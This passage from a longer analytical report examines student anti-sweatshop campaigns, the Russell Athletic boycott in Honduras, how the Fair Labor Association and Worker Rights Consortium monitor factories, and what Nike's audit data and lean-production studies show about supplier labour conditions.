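The consortium kept growing despite Nike's opposition, from 44 universities at its start to 58 by October 2000 and about 186 a decade later. In August 2017, after a two-year campaign by Georgetown students, Nike signed a licensing contract with the university that guaranteed the consortium independent access to Nike's suppliers. In *These Georgetown Students Fought Nike—and Won*, published in The Nation, the students called it the first contract of its kind.

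Student turnover makes such long campaigns difficult. At the University of Kentucky, the USAS chapter lapsed after its founders graduated, and new students revived it in October 2017. Within that academic year, they got similar terms written into the university's Nike contract. In Liberation News, they attributed this success to the impression the earlier chapter had left on administrators.

Permanent committees can also keep the work going. In 2022–23 Michigan's labour-standards committee began investigating whether Hong Seng Knitting, a Nike supplier, had stolen wages and retaliated against workers who resisted (University of Michigan (2023)). Penn State students petitioned their university to suspend its Nike contract over violations in Thailand (Penn State (2023)).

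### A small share of the factory's work

Even a university that enforces its code has limited influence over a factory that mostly sews for other customers. In 1998 an executive at Sara Lee, which owned the Champion brand, relayed another company's threat to stop doing business with colleges because they were "not a big enough piece of our business". In 2005 The Nation's *Students Confront Sweatshops* reported that the big brands made college clothing in thousands of factories and that it was only a small fraction of their output.

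In 2005 USAS proposed that licensees buy from a set of approved factories that made only college clothing, paid a living wage and either had an independent union or belonged to their employees. These factories would supply 25 per cent of the goods in the first year and 75 per cent by the third. The Nation reported that workers typically earned 1 to 2 per cent of the retail price, so doubling their wages would add 25 to 50 cents to the cost of a $25 sweatshirt, before any mark-up. Scott Nova, the consortium's director, said the plan would offer factories stable orders at fair prices, which would make it profitable to follow a code.

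Joe Bozich, whose company Knights Apparel was the largest maker of licensed college sportswear, tested part of this idea without the guaranteed orders. In 2010 he opened Alta Gracia, a factory in the Dominican Republic, on the premises of a Korean-owned cap factory that had made goods for Nike and Reebok. Nova told NPR (2013) that 3,500 people lost their jobs when the cap factory closed in 2007. Alta Gracia's 130 unionised workers earned $114 a week when the minimum wage was $33, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Crim*.

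Universities gave the Alta Gracia factory a good deal of help. Georgetown bought its welcome T-shirts for new students from the factory, and its bookstore ranked third in Alta Gracia sales among those run by Follett, a national chain. But the factory took years to approach breaking even, and Georgetown researchers forecast that it would not make a profit until 2015 (Georgetown University). Although universities could decide who sold shirts with their logos, the factory still depended on customers choosing its shirts.

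The factory closed for good in 2021. The Worker Rights Consortium's *Alta Gracia Workers Have Received Their Severance, on Time and in Full* (2021) reports that it had paid a living wage for more than a decade, which by then was 2.5 times what other Dominican garment factories paid. Some universities waived royalties to help it meet its final bills. Workers received an average of $5,145 each in severance, nearly a year's wages. Alta Gracia showed that a factory with committed buyers could pay this much for years, but it did not show that such a factory could support itself.

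### Russell Athletic in Honduras

The students' biggest victory was over Russell Athletic, a sportswear company that belonged to Fruit of the Loom. Unlike Nike, Fruit of the Loom owned its Honduran factories. Workers at one of them, Jerzees de Honduras, had formed a union and were trying to negotiate a contract. Russell closed the plant in early 2009, and 1,200 people lost their jobs. The Worker Rights Consortium found that the company had persistently harassed union supporters and that the closure was almost certainly retaliation.

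Universities acted within weeks. The University of Washington ended Russell's licence in a letter of 13 February that cited reports by both monitoring bodies (University of Washington, *UW terminates licensing agreement with apparel maker Russell Corporation*, 2009). Michigan followed ten days later. Its committee had dealt with Russell over an earlier labour dispute and concluded that the company had taken almost none of the steps it had promised then (University of Michigan, *Ending the Business of Injustice*).

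More than 80 universities had dropped Russell by the summer, many of them under pressure from USAS chapters, according to Columbia Magazine's *Universities’ Boycott Wins Garment Workers Right to Unionize*. The consortium later said that more than 100 universities had taken action.

Russell and the union signed an agreement on 14 November 2009. Nova (2009), in *WRC Update*, summarised its terms:

- Russell would open a new unionised factory, Jerzees Nuevo Día ("new day"), near the old one.
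- It would offer a job to every former Jerzees de Honduras worker, there or at another of its plants.
- It would recognise the union at once and begin negotiating a contract.
- It would pay into a welfare fund for the former workers.
- It would stay neutral when workers at its other Honduran plants decided whether to unionise, and give the union federation, the CGT, access to them.
- An ombudsman and a mediation process would deal with disputes.

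Jack Mahoney, a USAS organiser, told the Los Angeles Times that it was the first time he knew of that anyone had reversed a company's decision.

Russell's ownership of the plant probably made the biggest difference. The company could not blame a supplier or settle the matter by moving its orders elsewhere, and it had the power to reopen the plant and rehire the staff. The universities also had evidence of a clear breach of their codes from two monitors that often disagreed. A union in Honduras could already state its demands, negotiate and check whether the company had met them. Few complaints about wages or overtime at a shared supplier would have all these advantages.

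The new factory opened in January 2010, and the union signed its first contract there in May 2011. Workers later organised six of Fruit of the Loom's seven Honduran plants. Other employers followed, and by the end of 2021, 22 union contracts covered nearly 46,000 people, about 44 per cent of the country's garment workers. Mark Anner, a labour researcher, gave these figures to Chua for *Fruit of the Loom Transformed Workers’ Rights in Honduras* (2025). Not every contract can be attributed to the boycott, but the consortium and the Maquila Solidarity Network, a labour rights group, both believe the 2009 agreement made this wider organising possible.

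The agreement did not prohibit closures, and from 2016 Fruit of the Loom shut one unionised garment factory after another. Jerzees Nuevo Día closed in April 2025. By December the company had closed its last three unionised garment and textile factories in Honduras and laid off about 4,000 people, according to the Maquila Solidarity Network's *Factory closures in Central America devastate garment workers and unions*. More than 7,000 people once worked in its unionised plants there, and over 90 per cent of those jobs have gone.

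Evangelina Argueta of the CGT called the closures union-busting, because the only sewing plant the company planned to keep was the one without a union. Fruit of the Loom (2025) blamed falling American demand and denied that it had moved the work to Asia. Its explanation is plausible but incomplete. Hanesbrands and Gildan also closed large Honduran factories, Delta Apparel went bankrupt, and Fruit of the Loom shut plants in the United States, El Salvador and Haiti too.

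Weak demand does not explain why the only non-union plant among the six sewing plants stayed open, though a random choice would have left it open one time in six. The consortium had not formally investigated the company's motives when it published *A Leading Garment Brand Exits the High Road* (2025). Nova still told Chua that the closures broke the spirit of the agreement, and union members have called on the company to reopen Jerzees Nuevo Día.

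## How the Fair Labor Association and the Worker Rights Consortium check factories

The universities that ended Russell's licences relied on two monitoring bodies. The Fair Labor Association gives companies six of the 19 seats on its board and inspects a sample of their suppliers. The Worker Rights Consortium (WRC) gives companies no board seats and mostly investigates factories after workers complain. Neither can fine a factory or order it to do anything, so both depend on buyers to act on their findings.

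### The Apparel Industry Partnership

The Association grew out of the Apparel Industry Partnership, which President Clinton convened in 1996. The Partnership's members included companies such as Nike, Reebok, Liz Claiborne, Patagonia and L.L. Bean. UNITE, the main American clothing union, also belonged, as did the Retail, Wholesale and Department Store Union and several human rights, consumer and religious groups. In *Corporate Social Responsibility and Freedom of Association Rights*, Anner (2012) recounted that the unions and campaigners wanted a living wage, public factory locations, a strict cap on hours and monitors free of company influence. The companies replied that other brands and big retailers such as Wal-Mart would never join on those terms.

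The companies also argued with the unions and campaigners over countries such as China, where the law does not allow independent unions. The companies at first resisted putting freedom of association in the code because they could not enforce it there, but they later agreed to include it. When the unions and campaigners proposed warning such governments that doing nothing could have consequences, the companies threatened to leave, and the proposal was dropped. Much of Anner's account comes from a union participant, and the companies might explain their motives differently.

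The Partnership announced its code on 14 April 1997, but its members could not agree on how to enforce it, and official talks stalled in spring 1998. That November, nine of the 18 members reached their own agreement without UNITE or the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, a religious group (Worldwide Faith News, 1998). Both groups rejected it, and the Interfaith Center objected that the agreement had no system for determining a living wage and no credible independent monitoring. Anner dates the unions' departure to April 1997, but reports from the time place it in November 1998.

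The agreement's text, the Apparel Industry Partnership's *Fair Labor Association, Charter Document, Preliminary Agreement* (1998), shows how much the unions' side had lost:

- **Wages.** Suppliers had to pay the legal minimum or the prevailing industry wage, whichever was higher, but not a living wage.
- **Outside monitoring.** Monitors would inspect at least 30 per cent of a company's factories during its first two or three years and about 10 per cent a year after that. The company chose and paid the monitor, although the Association would at first refund up to half the cost. The company also suggested which factories to inspect, and the Association would normally accept its list.
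- **Factory names.** Each company gave the Association's director a full list of its factories, which staff had to keep secret.

Some labour advocates still thought the agreement was worth having. The International Labor Rights Fund (1998) endorsed it a month later. The department store union did not sign, but one of its officials called it the best agreement of its kind she had seen, according to a news report on the activist website APSN (1998). Because the unions had left, the new body would have no workers' organisation on its board when it judged whether workers were free to organise.

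### Who votes and who pays

The Fair Labor Association's first board was to have six company members, six members from labour and non-governmental groups, and a chair. The Apparel Industry Partnership's *Fair Labor Association Charter Document* (1999) added one university seat as student protests spread, and universities later gained five more.

Under the Fair Labor Association's *Charter Document* (2021), the board can accredit a company or put it under special review by a simple majority. It needs two-thirds of each of its three groups (companies, universities and labour) to change the code, change the share of factories to be inspected or expel a company. The university and labour members therefore have enough votes to put a company under review even if all six company members object, but any three company members can block an expulsion.

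Unions have recently gained seats on the Fair Labor Association's board. The association's *Board of Directors* page for 2026 lists Nike, adidas, lululemon and Patagonia among the companies represented. Two of the six labour and civil society members come from unions, Öz İplik-İş in Turkey and a federation of textile and leather workers in Pakistan. Irit Tamir of Oxfam America, who left the board that year, called the increase in union representation "so critical", according to the association's *FLA announces 2027 Fair Labor Global Summit at July board meeting* (2026).

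Companies pay the Fair Labor Association annual dues based on their revenue, and universities pay dues too. Anner found from tax filings that the Association had an income of $4.35 million in 2010. Dues made up $3.7 million of this, and about two-thirds of the dues came from companies. Companies also paid some $360,000 in monitoring and workshop fees. Apple later joined and paid $250,000 in dues. Nike had also paid the Association money to settle the Kasky lawsuit.

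The dues matter because membership is voluntary. A company that finds the Association too strict can move to a scheme such as Worldwide Responsible Apparel Production, which an industry trade group helped found with $1.3 million. Anner argued that this pressures the Association's staff to avoid anything that might drive members away.

### Accreditation and the yearly sample

The Association accredits companies, not individual factories. To qualify, a company must have a working system for enforcing the code, correct the violations that monitors find, and take steps to stop serious ones from recurring at its other suppliers. In 1998 the plan was to renew accreditation every year, but the 2021 charter provides for renewal every three years.

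A company can therefore be accredited while a supplier has serious problems. In March 2023 a Salvadoran union federation complained about Westtex Apparel, a factory that supplied Next Level Apparel and '47 Brand. Among other things, the federation alleged that the factory had illegally dismissed three union leaders. The Fair Labor Association was still tracking the corrective plan in January 2026 (*Westtex Apparel El Salvador*, 2026), and it accredited Next Level that October. This is consistent with its rules, under which it judges how a company responds to violations. But the charter also lets an accredited company say publicly that its products were made "in Compliance with the Fair Labor Association Standards", which a shopper could easily take as a judgment of the factories.

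The Association's staff now choose the monitor for each factory, which fixes one of the worst flaws in the 1998 agreement. A firm cannot monitor a factory where it did labour compliance work in the previous year. There are also limits on how much other business it can do with the brand, although the Association's director can waive these limits. In January 2026 the Association had 96 approved assessors in 22 countries, according to the Fair Labor Association's *Assessments* page.

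Monitors for the Fair Labor Association visit only a small share of factories. In 2005 they made 140 unannounced inspections at 99 factories, according to the Association. Anner put the yearly sample in that decade at about 3 per cent of members' suppliers, while the Association's *Workplace Monitoring Reports* page from around 2019 put it at about 5 per cent, chosen at random. The Association's current *Factory assessments* page still describes a random sample but no longer gives a percentage, and says the choice of factories depends partly on a company's accreditation status, its history with the Association and known labour risks.

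The Fair Labor Association's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) recorded 59 factory assessments in 18 countries, with interviews of 2,782 workers. That was about one factory for each of the Association's 58 member companies, some of which buy from hundreds of factories. In 2022 the Association stopped its standard factory assessments for businesses that belong only as university licensees, according to its *Manufacturing Assessments* page, even though student protests over university clothing had led many of them to join.

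The Association publishes its routine reports online with a corrective plan but omits the factory's name. One *Independent External Factory Assessment*, from September 2024, covers a Cambodian supplier of the clothing company Roots. It gives the number of workers as 412 and lists 13 violations of the rules on employment relationships and two of those on freedom of association. A worker at the factory who found the report could not be sure it described her own workplace.

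In February 2019, however, the Association voted to end the secrecy over supplier lists by requiring members to publish them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Labor and Human Rights Groups Urge Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives and Business Associations* (2019). The Association also names the factory when it reports on a formal complaint, as it did with Westtex.

### The Worker Rights Consortium

Students, labour experts and some of the unions that had left the Partnership helped create the WRC as an alternative. Its board consists of university representatives, students and labour rights experts. University fees and grants pay for much of its work, and it takes no money from clothing companies. According to Locke and colleagues, the WRC holds that monitoring must be completely independent of brands and factories to be effective.

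A WRC investigation usually begins with a complaint from workers or a local group. Investigators interview workers away from the factory so that managers cannot see who is talking or coach workers beforehand. They also examine records and hear the employer's side. The WRC then publishes a report naming the factory and presses the brands that buy from it to have the violations corrected.

Some inspections start with a public buyer instead. The WRC monitors factories for San Francisco, which sets labour standards for the clothing its vendors supply. It first assessed Dong Thanh, a Vietnamese factory, for the city in 2019 and returned in 2022 on behalf of San Francisco, Madison in Wisconsin and a group that promotes sweatshop-free public purchasing. It assessed the factory again in 2025, when 226 people worked there, according to the WRC (2025).

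The two bodies compare as follows in 2026.

| | Fair Labor Association | Worker Rights Consortium |
|---|---|---|
| Who governs | Six members each from companies, universities, and labour and civil society, plus a chair | Universities, students and labour rights experts |
| Who pays | Companies and universities | Universities, grants and public buyers, but no clothing companies |
| What triggers an inspection | Selection from members' suppliers, or a complaint | Usually a complaint, sometimes a public buyer's contract |
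| What it publishes | Routine reports without the factory's name, complaint reports with it | Reports that name the factory |

The WRC has much less reach. From 2002 to 2010 it carried out 56 inspections by Anner's count, while the Association carried out 805.

### Anner's study of 805 audits

Anner wanted to know whether company influence affected which violations the Association's monitors found. He read all 805 audits from those years and sorted the 14,401 violations in them by type. Health and safety made up 40 per cent, and wages, benefits and hours another 31 per cent. Freedom of association made up 5 per cent.

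The low figure could mean that suppliers rarely interfered with unions. To check, Anner calculated the average number of such violations per factory in each country and compared it with two independent ratings of countries' labour rights. The two ratings agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The Association's results matched them only weakly, at 0.16 and 0.31. Both ratings put Guatemala among the worst countries, yet monitors recorded no violation of freedom of association there in nine years.

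The Association also investigated 19 outside complaints in this period, in which freedom of association made up 32 per cent of the violations. The comparison is not entirely fair, because unions and their allies bring many of the complaints and are more likely to complain about a dismissed organiser than about a missing fire extinguisher. Still, the complaints show that investigators could document violations of freedom of association when somebody told them where to look.

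In Vietnam, Better Work, a factory inspection programme run by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank, found every factory it assessed in breach of freedom of association. The Fair Labor Association's monitors there found, on average, a breach of one of their 24 benchmarks on the subject. At one Adidas supplier in 2007 they found two breaches, one of which was the removal of suggestion boxes for "maintenance". Much of the gap arose because the Association's early audits in Vietnam applied national law, while Better Work applied international conventions.

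Violations of freedom of association were also the least likely to be corrected. The Scholars Strategy Network's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Programs are No Substitute for Workers' Rights*, Anner's own summary of the study, reports that 38.5 per cent were fully or partly corrected, compared with an average of about 72 per cent for other violations and 85.5 per cent for child labour. These are the Association's own figures for 2007 to 2010, and it had no reason to understate its success. The proposed remedy was to write a policy in nearly half the cases and training in about a quarter. A policy may help a manager who does not know the law, but it will do little to stop one who is deliberately getting rid of a union. Anner found no case in which a supplier was penalised.

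He attributed the pattern to companies' incentives. Child labour or a locked exit can cause a scandal, so brands want to hear about it early. A strong union can strike and bargain for higher wages, which reduces a brand's control over its supply chain. Companies also assume that few customers care whether a factory has a union. They don't have to tell monitors what to ignore if the Association's staff know that members can leave.

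A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that interference with a union is hard to detect, as Nike had said of its own audits. Anner noted that a short visit leaves too little time to establish a pattern or win workers' trust. His percentages cannot separate this difficulty from company influence, and he acknowledged that his data did not support firm conclusions about how effective the monitoring was. The percentages do show that a clean audit is poor evidence that workers are free to organise.

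### The dispute over company influence

The Association's handling of Russell Athletic is stronger evidence of company influence, because an expert had already found the violation. In October 2008 the Association sent consultants to the headquarters of Russell's parent company in Kentucky. They found no document linking the closure of Jerzees de Honduras to the union and concluded that demand for fleece had fallen. An auditing firm then went to Honduras and reported no evidence "beyond a shadow of doubt" that the factory had been hostile to the union. The firm had interviewed many workers inside the factory and in groups, sometimes with a manager outside the door.

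After ten challenges from labour groups and the Honduran union federation, the Association turned to Adrian Goldin, an ILO consultant. He found that the closure was due, at least to a significant extent, to the union's existence and activity. The Association considered all three reports and still decided that the closure was "principally a business matter". It changed its position and put Russell under review only after universities began to drop the company and after a board member, Lynda Yanz of the Maquila Solidarity Network, pressed the case internally.

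The Association had in effect required the workers to prove their case. Yet under its own benchmarks, which Anner reprinted, an employer accused of closing a factory to avoid a union must provide proof of its reasons. One case does not show how the Association treats every complaint, but the difficulty of detecting violations cannot explain why it set Goldin's finding aside.

Anner had similar doubts about the Fair Labor Association's 2012 investigation of Foxconn, Apple's supplier in China. Apple reportedly paid a six-figure sum for the investigation. The report was 197 pages long, while most of the association's reports were under 16. It described unpaid overtime and injuries in detail but did not mention Apple's orders as a possible cause of the long hours.

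The Association responds that company participation gives it power over factories. Auret van Heerden, its president at the time of Anner's study, argued that a big brand's contract influences a supplier more than local labour law does, and that the founders had "harnessed the power of the contract" for public benefit. The Association said its correction rate on union rights was low because such cases are complex and take longer to resolve. Cividep India, a member group with a seat on the board, said in a recruitment leaflet from the Fair Labor Association (2025) that direct access to brands helped it raise problems and get them corrected.

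The Association's results for 2025 give this defence some support. Its mediators, who try to settle disputes before a formal complaint, helped 21 unlawfully dismissed union leaders get their jobs back and obtained $600,000 in wages and severance after one factory closed abruptly. It also worked with Nike on Hong Seng Knitting, the Thai supplier that the University of Michigan's committee had investigated. Workers there received all the pay they were owed for unpaid leave early in the Covid-19 pandemic, though only after what the Association called "years of stalemate". These are the Association's own claims, but a monitor without access to the brands might have found reinstatements and back pay harder to get. These results came from mediation and a special investigation, not from the yearly sample.

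Complaint systems also have a weakness, because workers must know how to complain and feel safe doing so. Central America and the Caribbean, where unions have long worked with American campaigners, accounted for 58 per cent of the complaints in Anner's study. Three complaints came from China and none from Vietnam, although those two countries had more than half the workers at members' suppliers. The WRC has the same problem because it relies on complaints. The best reason to keep inspecting a random sample of factories is that it includes some where nobody has complained.

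## What Nike's own audit data show about factory conditions

Nike's own staff inspected far more of its suppliers than the Fair Labor Association's monitors did, but the company kept the results confidential for years. It then gave researchers at MIT its audit records for 1998 to 2005, which covered more than 800 factories in 51 countries. Locke and colleagues used these records to study whether conditions improve at factories that a brand monitors. Conditions improved slightly on one of Nike's two measures and worsened slightly on the other.

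### The M-Audit score and the compliance rating

Nike began its most thorough inspection, the M-Audit, in summer 2002. It scored each factory from 0 to 100, with 100 meaning full compliance with the code, and each of the audit's more than 80 items was worth a set number of points. Nike announced these audits in advance.

In June 2001, Nike introduced a compliance rating that graded factories from A to D. The local compliance manager assigned the grade using everything Nike knew about the factory from M-Audits, shorter safety inspections, Fair Labor Association reports and visits by Nike staff. Nike's managers used the grade more often than the score to guide their orders because the grade was easier to understand.

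The grade also depended on how promptly a factory corrected its violations. To get an A, a factory could have no more than five minor problems outstanding on its action plan and no more than 20 per cent of the plan's items overdue. A factory with a B could have more minor problems and up to 30 per cent of items overdue. A serious violation led to a C or a D, but so could many missed deadlines, so a factory's grade could fall even if it treated workers no worse than before.

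### How the factories scored

The 575 factories that had an M-Audit averaged 65 on their first one. The standard deviation was 16, so roughly two-thirds scored between 49 and 81. The worst scored about 20 and the best about 90.

Scores varied little by product. Shoe factories averaged 68, clothing factories 66 and equipment factories 64, and differences that small could be due to chance. Scores varied much more by region. Factories in the Americas averaged 77, and those in Europe, the Middle East and Africa averaged 71. The average was 61 in Nike's northern Asian region, which included China and Vietnam, and 58 in its southern Asian region, which included India and Indonesia.

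Locke and colleagues took the overall average to mean that conditions were "not as terrible as one might fear". But it is hard to tell from an average score how serious the violations were, since a factory could lose points for underpaying its workers or for failing to write down a policy. The compliance ratings show severity better. Of the 3,686 grades that Nike assigned from 2001, 68 per cent were As or Bs, 19 per cent were Cs and 13 per cent were Ds. The Cs and Ds, nearly a third of the total, indicated either a serious violation or a large backlog of corrections.

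### Whether the factories improved

By the time of the study, Nike had carried out a second M-Audit at 117 factories, and their average score had risen from 64 to 70. Five factories had a third audit and averaged 82, but that is too few to mean much.

The six-point rise is modest given how widely factories' scores varied. It probably doesn't reflect a rebound from unusually bad first results, because the factories audited more than once had started out about level with those audited only once. But they were not a random sample, because Nike was more likely to return to its "strategic partners" (the suppliers it most wanted to keep), to factories that did a lot of their work for Nike, and to factories in countries with a weak rule of law.

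The researchers argued that these biases roughly cancelled out, since strategic partners tended to score well and the other two groups badly. But this argument covers only the factories' scores, not how fast they improved. A supplier that expected years of orders from Nike had more reason than most to improve, so the 117 factories may have improved faster than the rest would have.

More factories had at least two compliance ratings. For 763 of them, the researchers compared the first grade with the most recent one.

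| Change in grade | Factories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Down three | 20 | 2.6% |
| Down two | 74 | 9.7% |
| Down one | 181 | 23.7% |
| No change | 323 | 42.3% |
| Up one | 116 | 15.2% |
| Up two | 42 | 5.5% |
| Up three | 7 | 0.9% |

Thirty-six per cent of the factories fell in grade, 42 per cent kept their grade and 22 per cent rose. The factories that fell lost 389 grades between them (20 × 3 + 74 × 2 + 181), and those that rose gained 221 (116 + 42 × 2 + 7 × 3). The table's figures therefore give a net loss of 168 grades across 763 factories, or an average of 0.22 each.

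The researchers concluded that conditions had stayed the same or worsened at almost 80 per cent of these suppliers. This accurately describes the grades but sounds worse than it is, because a factory that started with an A could not improve its grade, and one that kept its A or B may have had few problems to begin with.

Stricter grading could also explain part of the decline. If an A counts as 4 and a D as 1, the average of all the grades Nike gave fell from 2.95 in 2002 to 2.55 in 2003. Conditions at hundreds of factories are unlikely to have deteriorated that much in a year. Nike's compliance staff told the researchers that the company had become more demanding. Nike had also introduced the M-Audit in the meantime, which lasts several days and can find old problems that a one-day inspection missed. The mix of factories that Nike graded also varied from year to year, but this cannot explain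 the declines in the table, which compares each factory with itself.

### Why the two measures disagreed

The M-Audit relied heavily on documents and company records, while the compliance rating was a more subjective judgement of how seriously managers took labour standards. Nike's compliance staff suggested that suppliers were learning to do well on the M-Audit by preparing better documents and perhaps coaching workers. The local staff who assigned the ratings knew the factories and were harder to fool. If this is right, some of the six-point rise came from better paperwork.

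The two measures also covered different groups of factories. The researchers did not report how the 117 factories with two M-Audits fared on the compliance ratings, so some of the disagreement may come from which factories Nike chose to audit again.

Neither measure can show what would have happened without monitoring, because every factory in the data was monitored. Conditions might have deteriorated further if Nike had done nothing. But several years of inspections did not raise most of these factories' grades, even though Nike had 90 compliance staff in 21 countries and had spent millions of dollars on the problem.

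The records also come from a single company, and mostly from its own employees, who might be inclined to make it look good. This possible bias makes the poor results more credible. People at other brands and monitoring bodies told the researchers that Nike's experience was by no means unique.

### What went with higher scores

To find out why some factories did better than others, the researchers ran regressions on the first M-Audit scores. A regression estimates how the score varies with one factor while holding the others constant. Two factors still mattered after the researchers accounted for each factory's region.

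One factor linked to audit scores was the rule of law in the factory's country, measured by an index of how much people trust the courts, contracts and the police to work. On its own, this explained 9 per cent of the variation in scores. A factory in a country ten percentile points higher on the index scored about two points more, or about one and a half after controlling for region.

*Codes in Context*, by Toffel, Short and Ouellet, found something similar in other companies' supply chains. Factories followed codes more closely in countries with protective labour laws and a free press, and when they supplied buyers in countries with wealthy, socially conscious consumers. Suppliers seem to comply best where governments already do more to protect workers, even though codes were supposed to make up for weak governments.

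The other factor was how often Nike's staff visited. Each additional visit was associated with a score about half a point higher. This was still true when the researchers left out visits by compliance staff, so more frequent labour inspections do not explain it. In their fieldwork, they found that production and quality specialists were visiting some factories to help them work more efficiently. Those factories could then plan better, which reduced overtime, and could afford to pay workers more.

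These are correlations, and causation in the second could easily run the other way, because Nike's production staff may have preferred to spend time at factories that were already well managed. The link with the rule of law is also hard to interpret, because countries with stronger courts tend to differ in many other ways, including wealth.

Larger factories scored lower and strategic partners higher, but neither difference was statistically significant once the researchers controlled for region. Surprisingly, foreign-owned factories did no worse than locally owned ones.

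Factories that did more of their work for Nike had lower scores. A factory that worked only for Nike scored about nine points lower than one that did almost nothing for it, or four to five points lower after allowing for region. This fits poorly with the idea that a brand gets better conditions where it has more power over a supplier. The researchers suggested that a factory with several customers may face pressure from all of them, and compliance managers confirmed that brands informally shared information about common suppliers.

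### Two Mexican factories with almost the same score

A single score can hide large differences between factories. *Beyond Corporate Codes of Conduct* (Locke and Romis, 2006) compared two Mexican plants that made T-shirts for Nike and other brands. The same Nike staff audited both, and workers at both belonged to the same national union. The researchers interviewed more than 90 people in 2005, including workers, factory owners, union leaders and Nike managers.

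| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| M-Audit score | 87 | 86 |
| Compliance rating | B | D |
| Average weekly pay | $86 | $68 |
| Overtime | Voluntary, within the limit | Compulsory, sometimes over the limit |
| T-shirts per worker per day | 150 | 80 |
| Labour cost per T-shirt | $0.11 | $0.18 |
| Workers | 487 | 1,100 |
| Share of output for Nike | 10% | 50% |

At Plant A, workers who wanted overtime asked for it. At Plant B, supervisors decided who had to stay, and the day shift, which was supposed to end at 5 p.m., often worked until 7 and sometimes until 10. Several workers said they worked more than Nike's limit of 60 hours a week, and Nike's own audits in 2003 and 2004 confirmed this.

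Workers at Plant A also had more say. Each morning they discussed with their supervisor how many shirts they could make that day, and they could suggest changes to how they did the work. Plant B's managers set the targets themselves. Both plants had a suggestion box, but Plant B posted the suggestions on the factory floor with the names of the workers who wrote them.

The M-Audit had picked up some of these problems. Plant B lost points for excessive overtime and for supervisors who yelled at workers, but it had perfect marks for record-keeping. Plant A lost about as many points for failing to document its policies on discrimination and harassment, so the two plants had similar total scores. The individual audit items and the compliance ratings both showed the difference between the plants.

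Locke and Romis did not present one plant as good and the other as bad. Plant B offered on-site day care, which Plant A did not, and some supervisors at Plant A had been abusive in the past. Apart from its overtime, Plant B complied with Nike's code and local labour law.

The researchers attributed the difference in conditions mainly to how each plant organised its work. Plant B used assembly lines, where each worker repeated a single task and earned more by doing it faster. Plant A had switched to lean production, a system based on Toyota's methods that reduces the stock of half-finished goods and makes workers responsible for checking quality. Plant A's owners had heard about the system in 2003 at a meeting with one of their global buyers, according to *Improving Work Conditions in a Global Supply Chain*, another version of the study, published in MIT Sloan Management Review.

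Plant A's workers now made whole shirts in teams of six and moved between machines. The change took 25 days of on-the-job training, and at first experienced workers produced only half as much as before. The company guaranteed most of their productivity bonus until they adjusted, to keep their pay from falling sharply. Output then rose from 120 to 150 shirts per worker a day, and average weekly pay rose from $68 to $86. Managers had spent so much on training that they were also wary of driving these workers away.

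This is a plausible explanation, but a comparison of two factories cannot prove it. Plant B specialised in more technical shirts, which may take longer to make, so the output figures are not strictly comparable. Plant A also had to compete for workers with other clothing factories near Mexico City, while Plant B was the only garment factory in a poor farming area. About a tenth of Plant B's workers came from China, spoke no Spanish and lived in the factory's dormitories, which would have made it very hard for them to leave.

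Locke and Romis replied that competition for workers could not be the whole explanation. They had also studied two Turkish plants that had the same owner, were in the same city and recruited from the same pool of workers. One paid wages on time and respected freedom of association, while the other underpaid its workers and dismissed those who tried to organise a union. But the two plants had similar production systems, so conditions can also differ greatly for reasons other than how a factory organises its work. Locke and Romis accepted that lean production does not automatically improve conditions, and that a factory's employment policies matter too.

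### Lean production at 300 suppliers

Nike later gave researchers a chance to test the idea on a much larger scale. It had been spreading lean production among its shoe suppliers since 2002 and then extended the programme to clothing. From 2009, suppliers paid tuition to send managers to Sri Lanka for eight weeks of training. Nike's staff then visited the factories to certify production lines that met its standard. The programme included no training on labour standards.

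Distelhorst, Hainmueller and Locke (2017), in *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?*, followed 300 clothing factories in 11 developing countries from 2009 to 2013. By the end, 64 of them had at least one certified lean line. The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much grades changed at factories that adopted lean production with how much they changed at the others over the same period. Their basic equation was:

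Grade = factory effect + period effect + α × lean + error

The factory effect captures whatever stays constant about a factory, such as its location. The period effect captures changes that affect all factories at once, such as stricter grading by Nike. "Lean" is 1 if the factory has a certified line and 0 otherwise, so α is the estimated effect of adopting the system.

Lean production raised factories' labour standards grades by an estimated 0.29 of a grade, with a likely range of roughly 0.1 to 0.5. It reduced the chance of a C or D by 15 percentage points. The improvement in grades became statistically significant after 18 months and exceeded half a grade after two years.

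Nike invited factories to join the programme instead of assigning them at random. It chose larger, long-term suppliers that seemed committed, and none refused. The method accounts for the possibility that these factories were better from the start, but not that they were already improving faster. The researchers checked for this and found no significant difference in trends during the two years before adoption. They also found no sign that more frequent audits explained the result.

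The estimate fell to 0.21 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance when each country was allowed to follow its own trend. A measure based on the share of a factory's production lines that were lean still showed a clear effect.

The benefits were also uneven. Grades rose by more than half a point in India, Malaysia and Thailand, though the Indian figure rests on only three factories that adopted the system. In China, which had nearly half the factories, grades did not improve. The researchers suggested that Chinese factories had converted fewer of their lines, or that lean production cannot work fully where workers have little chance to speak up. They also found no clear effect on health and safety grades, and earlier research at a Chinese shoe factory had found that lean production made work more dangerous.

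The researchers analysed 442 audits in more detail to see what the labour grades reflected. The best predictors of a factory's grade were whether it calculated and paid wages accurately and whether it gave workers one day off in seven. This fits the explanation from Plant A that managers who invest in training have more reason to pay workers properly and keep them. That explanation would also explain why there was less improvement in fire safety and chemical storage, which matter less to whether a worker stays.

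The same records show that, about two decades after Nike adopted its code, its clothing suppliers in these 11 countries still got a C or D in 41 per cent of labour audits and 57 per cent of health, safety and environmental audits. When Nike audited a factory's labour standards again, the grade stayed the same 73 per cent of the time. Factories with more previous audits did not clearly get better grades. These results are not directly comparable with those from 2001 to 2004, which also covered shoe and equipment factories and richer countries, but they provide no evidence that repeated inspections had eventually solved the problem.

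### Evidence from other companies

Studies of other brands have mostly reached similar conclusions. According to Distelhorst and colleagues, Locke's 2013 book found that conditions had improved at some factories but stagnated or worsened at many others, even though global companies had invested for years in auditing and compliance staff.

Some results are better. Amengual, Distelhorst and Tobin (2019) studied a clothing and equipment retailer with a strong reputation for its work on labour conditions. The retailer persuaded factories to improve and dropped those with poor records, but it did not reward better conditions with more orders.

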